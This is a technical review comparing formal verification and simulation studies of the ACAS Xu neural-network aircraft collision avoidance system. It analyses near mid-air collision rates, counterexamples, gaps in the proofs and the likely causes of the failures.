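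Random sampling shows that the networks are unsafe, finding one NMAC in about 88,000 encounters at equal altitude. The computing times that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported imply about 3,000 simulations per second, so the first NMAC would appear after roughly half a minute. The backward search is no faster at finding a first counterexample, but it finds NMACs at aircraft speeds where sampling found none.

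When the altitudes change, an NMAC in this model requires the aircraft to be within 500 ft of each other at the second when they lose vertical separation. At a relative speed of around 900 ft/s, they are that close for only about a second, but the starting values of τ span 135 seconds. This accounts for most of the difference between 17.07 and 0.07.

In the sampled NMACs at equal altitude, the intruder's average speed was 997.8 ft/s and the ownship's was 133.4 ft/s, which agrees with the counterexamples from the backward search. The paper describes these NMACs as having mostly slow intruders and fast ownships, which contradicts the speeds it reports.

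Another inconsistency affects the comparison itself. The paper gives a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s for the intruder's speed, but speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with an average of 997.8 ft/s cannot have a standard deviation above 119 ft/s, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If only the minimum is wrong, sampling found an NMAC with an intruder slower than 890 ft/s, and it found NMACs over a wider range of intruder speeds than the table shows.

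Bak and Tran did not report how many of the encounters would have ended in an NMAC without any system, but geometry gives a good estimate. The intruder's bearing is random, so its straight path relative to the ownship is equally likely to point in any direction. The share that passes within 500 ft is the width of the NMAC region divided by the circumference of the starting circle:

1,000 / (2π × 62,000) ≈ 0.26%

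In a batch of 1.5 million, that is about 3,900 NMACs when the aircraft fly straight, compared with 17 when the networks are in control. Checking the distance only once a second probably missed about a fifth of the NMACs that occurred with the networks in control, but this hardly changes the result. Under these ideal conditions, the networks reduced the number of NMACs by a factor of nearly 200. They still can't be proved safe, because a proof would require that no NMACs occur.

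### What 150 million runs without a hit can exclude

Sampling found no equal-altitude NMAC with an intruder slower than 927.6 ft/s, although the backward search proves that such NMACs exist. The two results are compatible if the dangerous starting states are rare enough. If they make up a share p of the sampled space, the chance that n independent runs all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Setting this to 5% gives p = ln 20 / n, which is 2.0 · 10⁻⁸ for n = 150 million. If 927.6 is the correct minimum, then with 95% confidence, less than about 2 in 100 million of the sampled starting states lead to NMACs with these slower intruders. About 1,140 in 100 million lead to equal-altitude NMACs of any kind, so the slower intruders account for at most one in several hundred of those NMACs. The same calculation applies to ownships faster than 452.3 ft/s.

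This bound complements the counterexample at 390.1 ft/s, which proves that a dangerous region exists but does not show how large it is. The bound holds only for uniformly drawn encounters. Real traffic is not spread evenly across speeds and headings, and a surveillance drone that circles over the same road every day could meet a rare geometry much more often than it would occur in random draws.

### A weak opponent for the backward search

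Uniform sampling is also the least efficient kind of simulation search. In most of the 300 million encounters, the aircraft would never have come near each other. If both aircraft flew straight, all four published counterexamples would have a horizontal miss distance below 5,000 ft, compared with only about 2.6% of uniform starts. An analyst who drew starts only from this band could sample it about 39 times as densely with the same number of runs. The analyst would still need some runs outside the band to find collisions in which the networks steer the ownship towards an intruder that would otherwise have passed further away.

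A guided search could do better than uniform sampling by focusing on speeds and bearings near earlier close calls, as the fuzzers do, but Bak and Tran did not test one. Their comparison shows that uniform sampling has trouble finding NMACs at unusual speeds, but not whether a good fuzzer would too.

### Gaps in the proofs

The certificates apply to the rounded system, but the networks in circulation do not round their inputs. An aircraft could use the rounded version. Bak and Tran suggest that this might even suit certification, because a controller that rounds its inputs behaves like a large lookup table and the analysis works for a network of any size or type. However, the number of inputs has to be small, because each one multiplies the number of cells.

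Rounding in steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees gives each network more than 20 billion cells, compared with fewer than 3 million states per network in the original table. The rounding is coarser at close range. When the intruder is 500 ft away, a single 250 ft cell spans nearly 30 degrees of bearing. Bak and Tran expect rounding to reduce performance only slightly, but they do not measure how well the rounded system avoids collisions in ordinary traffic.

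Checking the distance once a second weakens the proof most for fast ownships, because their encounters include the highest closing speeds. A head-on pass at 2,400 ft/s crosses the 1,000 ft danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so the crossing can easily start and end between two checks.

The gap is somewhat narrower than it appears from these numbers. The proof covers every possible starting distance beyond 60,760 ft, so it also covers the same encounter begun half a second later, when the checks occur at different points along the path. The proof can miss an NMAC only if that small shift in the timing of the advisories is enough to avoid it. This is possible because turning for half a second more or less can move a fast aircraft by hundreds of feet later on. A simple remedy is to enlarge the danger zone, to a radius of about 1,300 ft at a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s. Bak and Tran mention that enlarging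 the sets could extend their method to continuous time, but they did not do it, and a proof that succeeds with a radius of 500 ft might fail with 1,300 ft.

Bak and Tran's paths also leave out some encounters because of how they treat altitude. The aircraft either stay at equal altitude from the start, or the path ends when they lose vertical separation. An intruder that descends through the ownship's altitude at 20 ft/s stays within 100 ft vertically for ten seconds, and it could come within 500 ft horizontally at any point during that time. Neither kind of path includes this case, but the HorizontalCAS analysis does because it continues after τ reaches zero.

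### A benchmark made of random tests

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) divides the full problem into a series of eight smaller ones, from T1, where only the intruder's starting position varies, to T8, where everything does. Sheikhi and Bak ran one million random simulations for each problem, with the intruder flying straight. The paper labels its collision rates both as percentages and as numbers per million, but a rate such as 0.2333 per million cannot come from a million runs, so this section treats them as percentages.

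| Problem | What varies | NMACs per million, same altitude | NMACs per million, changing altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | position, heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | position, intruder's speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | both speeds, heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | position, both speeds | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | position, both speeds, heading | 8 | 0 |

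T8 matches the uniform sampling of 2022, which found 11.4 NMACs per million at equal altitude. T8's result of 8 is well within chance variation of that figure. The higher rates in T1 to T5 are probably due to the choice of fixed values, since the aim was to find starting states that violate the safety requirement.

In T1, the ownship flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 1,019 ft/s. If neither turned, about 2,600 runs per million would be NMACs, and checks once a second would register about 1,800 of them. With the networks in control, the simulations registered 2,333. The networks therefore gave no net protection for this pair of speeds and this heading, although they prevent more than 99% of NMACs over the full range.

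A system that turns the ownship away can still fail like this if it makes roughly the same turn in every encounter. With speeds and headings fixed, an intruder on a track far to the ownship's left passes on the left, and one on a track far to the right passes on the right. The miss distance changes smoothly between these extremes, so some track in the middle must still lead to a collision, and the turn only changes which one. To remove the collision, the controller has to send neighbouring encounters to opposite sides and keep each one on its assigned side, so that the outcomes jump across the whole 1,000 ft zone. In the tail chase, the networks turned right when the ownship was already safely to the left, which suggests that they put the dividing line between the two sides in the wrong place or had none.

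Sheikhi and Bak also let the intruder hold a constant turn. At equal altitude, T8 then produced between 411 and 599 NMACs per million, depending on the turn, compared with 8 for straight flight. This is not typical traffic, because an aircraft that never stops turning flies in circles and may come past more than once. But the increase of 50 to 75 times shows that the results depend heavily on the intruder flying straight, which the backward proofs also assume. The benchmark proposes further variants with position errors of 100 ft, turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second, and delays of up to a quarter of a second, but gives no results for them.

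Sheikhi and Bak believe that current tools cannot fully verify T8, and they propose the easier problems as intermediate goals. But random tests found NMACs at equal altitude in all eight problems, so no tool can prove any of them safe over its whole range at that altitude. A verifier could still prove parts of each range safe, as the backward search did for fast ownships. With changing altitude, the million runs found no NMACs in six of the eight problems. T8 is one of those six, but the larger samples of 2022 contained about seven such NMACs in 150 million runs, so it is unsafe there too. Whether the other five are safe is still unknown.

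## Where the findings agree and where they diverge

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues certified all ten of their encounters as safe, while Bak and Tran, using the same networks, usually found a collision in less than a minute. Both results can be correct because the two teams analysed different encounters. The table below compares the main studies' assumptions. It omits adaptive stress testing, which nobody appears to have run on these networks.

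| Study | System | Speeds of ownship and intruder (ft/s) | Starting distance (ft) | Time between advisories; delay | Intruder | Sensor noise | Collision check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' simulation | 45 networks, with adjusted scores | from traffic model | from traffic model | 1 s; not reported | manoeuvres at random | yes | not reported | 1.45 NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
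| Fuzzing (MDPFuzz) | 45 networks | below 1,100 | not reported | not reported | probably straight | none reported | "collision", distance not given | about 136 crashes in 12 hours |
| Cell method | HorizontalCAS | 200 and 185 | any, if altitudes differ enough; otherwise edge of range | 1 s; none | straight | none | every second | safe |
| Cell method | ACAS sXu networks | 186 and 142 | any, if altitudes differ enough; otherwise edge of range | 1 s; none | straight, or turning slightly | none | every second | safe |
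| Interval method | 5 of the 45 networks | 700 and 600 | 8,000 | 1 s; 1 s | straight | none | continuous | 90.3% of starts safe |
| Star sets | 5 of the 45 networks | ten pairs | 43,736 to 120,000 | 2 s; none | straight | none | apparently every 2 s | all ten safe |
| Backward search | 45 networks, rounded state | 100–1,200 and 0–1,200 | over 60,760 | 1 s; none | straight | none | every second | NMACs; safe at some speeds |
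| Uniform sampling | 45 networks | 100–1,200 and 0–1,200 | 60,760 to 63,160 | 1 s; none | straight | none | every second | 17 NMACs per 1.5 million at equal altitude |
| 2023 benchmark | 45 networks | fixed or varied | varies by problem | 1 s; none | straight, or constant turn | none | every second | NMACs in all eight problems at equal altitude |

Only the developers' simulation included noise, and only the interval method was designed to check every moment of each second. The backward search and the uniform sampling share almost all their assumptions because Bak and Tran designed them to be compared.

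### Looking for a contradiction

In all the reachability studies, both aircraft keep their speeds constant throughout an encounter, so a counterexample can contradict a certificate only if the certificate covers the counterexample's pair of speeds.

The four counterexamples that Bak and Tran traced have ownship and intruder speeds of 140 and 1,113; 114 and 1,100; 964 and 1,198; and 111 and 390 ft/s. None of these pairs matches the interval study's 700 and 600 ft/s, the ten star-set pairs, or the 200 and 185 ft/s that two teams certified. The ownship speed of 964 ft/s is closest to the range in which Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe, falling 36 ft/s below it. It is also close to the ownship's 955 ft/s in the left abeam encounter, where the intruder flies at 1,050 ft/s, but in that encounter the aircraft stay at the same altitude and the intruder's relative heading differs by 67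 degrees.

The counterexamples therefore neither refute nor confirm the certificates. Twelve of the certificates for the compressed networks cover exactly one pair of speeds each, and a search over a continuous range has practically no chance of sampling any of those pairs. The lack of contradiction would be expected even if the networks were unsafe at many other speeds.

The simulations could realistically have contradicted the proof only for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, where the proof covers a continuous range of speeds. About 18% of Bak and Tran's random encounters had such an ownship, which makes 27 million encounters at equal altitude. By geometry, about 70,000 of these would have been NMACs if both aircraft had flown straight. With the networks in control, the simulations registered none, so with 95% confidence the rate of detectable NMACs at these speeds is below about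 1 in 9 million. The proof covers networks that receive a rounded state, but the simulations appear to have used the exact state, so the absence of NMACs is useful evidence that the rounding did not hide a common failure.

### Certificates outside the dangerous speeds

At equal altitude, every NMAC in the random sample had an ownship no faster than 452.3 ft/s and an intruder no slower than 927.6 ft/s. About 7% of the permitted speed combinations meet both conditions. The NMAC rate among them was about 157 per million encounters, compared with 11 per million overall.

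None of the certificates, including those for HorizontalCAS and ACAS sXu, covers a pair of speeds in this region, so the analysts proved the networks safe only at speeds where random sampling had found no collisions. The intruder tail chase, at 463 and 900 ft/s, falls just outside it. The published minimum intruder speed of 927.6 ft/s may be too high, since it does not fit the published standard deviation, but it would have to fall to 600 ft/s for the region to include another star-set encounter, left gaining.

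They could test their tools by analysing a small region around one of the known counterexamples. A sound tool that uses the same networks, timing and motion model must fail to certify that region. This test would be especially useful for nnenum, whose motion model has no error bound.

The studies also differ in starting distance. The interval study starts with the intruder 8,000 ft away and the ownship flying straight. In Bak and Tran's four traces, the ownship had already been turning for 43 to 75 seconds when the intruder reached that distance. These encounters never pass through the interval study's starting states, so a certificate from 8,000 ft would not have covered them even if the speeds had matched.

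Eight of the ten star-set encounters, which start with the intruder 43,736 ft away, have a milder version of this problem. In three of the four traces, the networks ordered the first turn when the intruder was more than 53,000 ft away, so the ownship may already be turning when an intruder from beyond sensor range gets that close.

The fuzzing crashes cannot be checked in the same way, because Pang and colleagues report how many there were but not their starting states. Their project site hosts the data, which may include the states. The fuzzer could not have found three of the four traced counterexamples, because their intruders fly faster than its 1,100 ft/s limit, one of them by only 0.3 ft/s.

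### Agreements

Random sampling and the backward search both found collisions between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In the sampled NMACs at equal altitude, the average speeds were 133 ft/s for the ownship and 998 ft/s for the intruder, close to the speeds in two of the four traces. The ownship's speed determines how far a turn moves it. A strong turn through 90 degrees takes 30 seconds and moves the ownship about 2,200 ft sideways at 114 ft/s, but about 21,000 ft at 1,100 ft/s. A slow ownship that turns the wrong way or for too long is therefore much less likely than a fast one to miss the intruder anyway.

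The cell method and the backward search both certified encounters with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. The results are for different networks, so neither replicates the other. The HorizontalCAS networks are smaller, and their proof assumes a strong turn of 3.5 degrees per second instead of 3. Together, the proofs show that two related controllers can handle an intruder slightly slower than the ownship.

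Two of the star-set certificates provide a closer check because they concern the compressed networks. The right isosceles encounter, at 1,146 and 1,145 ft/s, lies within the speed range that Bak and Tran certified and starts beyond 60,760 ft, as their proof requires. The left abeam encounter also has speeds at which they found the rounded system safe at equal altitude, but it starts at 43,736 ft, so their result covers it only if an aircraft could reach that state from farther away. The methods used different intervals between advisories, and one of them rounded the state, so their agreement suggests that these results do not depend on either difference.

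Julian and Kochenderfer could not certify HorizontalCAS when both aircraft flew at the same speed, which they attributed to over-approximation. Later work using star sets certified the head-on encounter with both aircraft at 600 ft/s, and the backward proof covers all equal speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. These results are for other networks, but they show that equal speeds do not in themselves prevent a proof.

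### Divergences

The backward search found collisions at speeds where 300 million random encounters produced none, including an intruder at 390 ft/s and an ownship at 964 ft/s. The collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, so they are real, though rare among uniformly drawn encounters.

The "not proved safe" results include 9.7% of the starts in the interval study, and HorizontalCAS with a 5% position error. Nobody has shown a collision behind most of these results. An inconclusive result is poor evidence either way. When analysts used a finer grid on two earlier inconclusive cases, they proved the ACAS sXu networks safe but found a real NMAC for the compressed networks with an ownship at 950 to 1,000 ft/s.

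The interval study did not run a simulation search of its uncertified starts, but one would take little computing time. These starts are equivalent to about 19,300 of the study's cells. At about 3,000 encounters per second, the simulation speed implied by the star-set study, running 100 random starts in each cell would take about 11 minutes, whereas the proof took 12 days. An NMAC would show that its cell contains an unsafe start, but finding none would not prove the cell safe.

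The studies also seem to disagree about which direction is most dangerous. Clavière and colleagues suggest the front left and front right, where they certified the smallest share of starts. In Bak and Tran's traces, three of the four intruders start in front and to one side. But all four are more than 120 degrees from the ownship's nose by the time they come within 8,000 ft, the distance at which the interval study begins, because the ownship has turned away from them. The interval study certified 85 to 100% of starts in those directions.

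The difference in speeds explains much of this. In all four traces, the intruder is faster than the ownship, so it can catch up from behind. In the interval study, the intruder is slower, so if it is behind the ownship it falls farther back unless the ownship turns. The interval study's map of dangerous directions therefore does not apply to a slow drone with a jet behind it.

### Why the NMAC rates cannot be compared

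Converted to NMACs or crashes per million encounters, the published results range from less than 0.1 to more than 2,000.

| Simulations | Per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, changing altitude | 0.05 |
| Uniform sampling, equal altitude | 11 |
| Developers' final 45 networks | 145 |
| Fuzzing with MDPFuzz | about 840 |
| 2023 benchmark, fixed speeds and heading (T1) | 2,333 |

The developers' rate is 13 times the uniform rate at equal altitude, but this does not mean that their version of the networks was less safe. Their encounter model concentrates on aircraft already close to a conflict, while most uniformly drawn encounters are harmless. Their sensors are also noisy, and their intruders manoeuvre. In the benchmark by Sheikhi and Bak, an intruder in a constant turn multiplied the NMAC rate of the fullest problem by 50 to 75.

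A fuzzer's rate is even harder to interpret, because it depends on where the fuzzer searches, how long it runs and how many near-duplicates it counts.

A fairer comparison would divide each rate by the rate in the same encounters without any avoidance system. For the simulations with straight-flying intruders, we can estimate this baseline from geometry. Over the full range of speeds at equal altitude, the networks leave about 0.5% of the NMACs that would occur in straight flight. In the dangerous region of slow ownships and fast intruders, they leave about 8%. In T1, which fixes one pair of speeds in that region and one heading, the figure is about 130%, so slightly more NMACs occur with the networks than without them. How well the networks appear to perform therefore depends heavily on which encounters the analyst includes. The developers did not publish a baseline, and simple geometry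 can't provide one because their traffic manoeuvres.

### What causes the collisions

The four traced collisions could come from the compression, from a flaw in the original table, from the limited range, or from an encounter geometry in which no turn avoids a collision.

Geometry is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the ownship is flying at 100 ft/s, the slowest speed permitted, an intruder 60,760 ft away takes about 47 seconds to arrive at the fastest closing speed. In that time, the ownship can turn 90 degrees and fly about 3,600 ft to the side. It therefore has enough time to avoid an intruder that flies straight and is detected at full range. A collision is unavoidable only if the encounter starts with the aircraft closer together, as in the interval study's head-on encounters, or if the intruder manoeuvres.

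The limited range explains little either. Even in the encounter where the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, the ownship could have escaped by ending the turn earlier. In the other three, the networks did not order a turn until the intruder was well within range, so a longer range would probably not have led to earlier turns.

That leaves the compression and the table, and there is evidence for each.

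Compression can cause NMACs, since the developers' first version of the 45 networks had 25% more of them than the table. It is also the more likely cause of the collision with the slow intruder, where the advisory changed just as the bearing jumped from −179° to 179°. A network may give −180° and 180° different scores, which a table should not do. In the other three traces, however, the bearing makes this jump four times in all, and the advisory never changes at that moment.

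Compression may also prevent some collisions. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output is continuous. An NMAC that occurs with the networks could therefore also occur with the table or be avoided by it, and the table could lead to NMACs that the networks avoid.

The argument that the table is at fault is based on the kind of error the networks make. In all four traces, the ownship keeps turning for too long. The table's rule against ending an alert too early encourages this by penalising a clear-of-conflict advisory after a turn if straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 ft of each other.

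This rule would do harm in the tail chase. When the networks order the right turn, straight flight would leave about 4,250 ft between the aircraft. Two seconds later this distance has fallen below 4,000 ft, so the rule would penalise ending the turn. But the turn itself reduces this distance, to about 1,400 ft after 22 seconds and 650 ft after 32. In the other two traces at equal altitude, stopping at the best moment would still have left only about 1,200 ft and 2,700 ft, so the rule would have penalised stopping throughout. HorizontalCAS similarly penalises giving clear of conflict after a turn while the aircraft are still on a collision course, and also penalises reversals.

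It is unclear whether the networks in circulation learned the 4,000 ft rule. The developers later removed the rule from the training data and applied it to the networks' output instead. Bak and Tran's simulations omit that step. If the networks in circulation were trained without the rule, something else kept the ownship turning in these encounters, and adding the rule back would probably not have helped.

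Pang and colleagues retrained the networks on actions that avoid the collision, rather than on the table's advisories. This could correct a fault whether the networks had learned it from the table or compression had introduced it, so the success of retraining does not settle where the fault came from.

Replaying the four counterexamples on the original table would directly test where the fault came from, but Bak and Tran do not report doing this. If the table also produces an NMAC from the same start, the networks may have learned the fault from it. If the aircraft pass safely, compression caused the fault, at least in that encounter. The result might depend on how the system reads the table, so a replay should test both the nearest grid point and interpolation.

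The early table may be hard to obtain, but HorizontalCAS is a partial substitute. Its code is open source, its decision process can be solved in a few minutes, and Julian and Kochenderfer write that the approach extends to other speeds. An analyst could generate a table for speeds of 114 and 1,100 ft/s, train networks on it, and simulate similar tail chases with both the table and the networks. This would show whether a table built with this kind of cost function can steer the ownship into a collision, but not whether the ACAS Xu table does.

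How to repair the system depends on whether the collisions come from the tables or from compressing them into networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores how to compress the tables while preserving safety. A system that falls back on the table wherever the networks differ from it, like the safety net for HorizontalCAS, would remove collisions caused by compression, but it would leave the table's own collisions in place and could restore some that the networks had removed.

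### The case for each method

One argument for simulation is that real intruders do not fly perfectly straight. In the tail chase, if the intruder changed its heading by one degree when the ownship began to turn, it would end up about 1,040 ft to the side of its original path, which would probably be enough to avoid that NMAC. Simulation can include such deviations, along with noise and changes of speed, and weight them by how often they occur. Aviation requirements are also often probabilistic. Clavière and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which allows failures if they are rare enough.

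Reachability analysis has more trouble with manoeuvring intruders. Julian and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder with at least as much control authority as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC. An analyst can assume a limit on the intruder's turn rate, but the largest limit certified for HorizontalCAS was 0.2 degrees per second, after retraining.

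The counterargument from reachability analysis is that a small deviation often moves a collision instead of removing it. If the intruder's path shifts by 1,040 ft, an encounter that started slightly to one side may now end in an NMAC. T1 supports this, since with the speeds and heading fixed, the networks prevented some collisions but caused at least as many others. Such failures also have little effect on averages if the traffic model rarely produces the relevant speeds. The intruders in the sampled NMACs flew at 927.6 ft/s (about 550 knots) or more, which may be rare in the developers' traffic. A slow drone that regularly flies at the same altitudes as jets would meet such intruders much more often.
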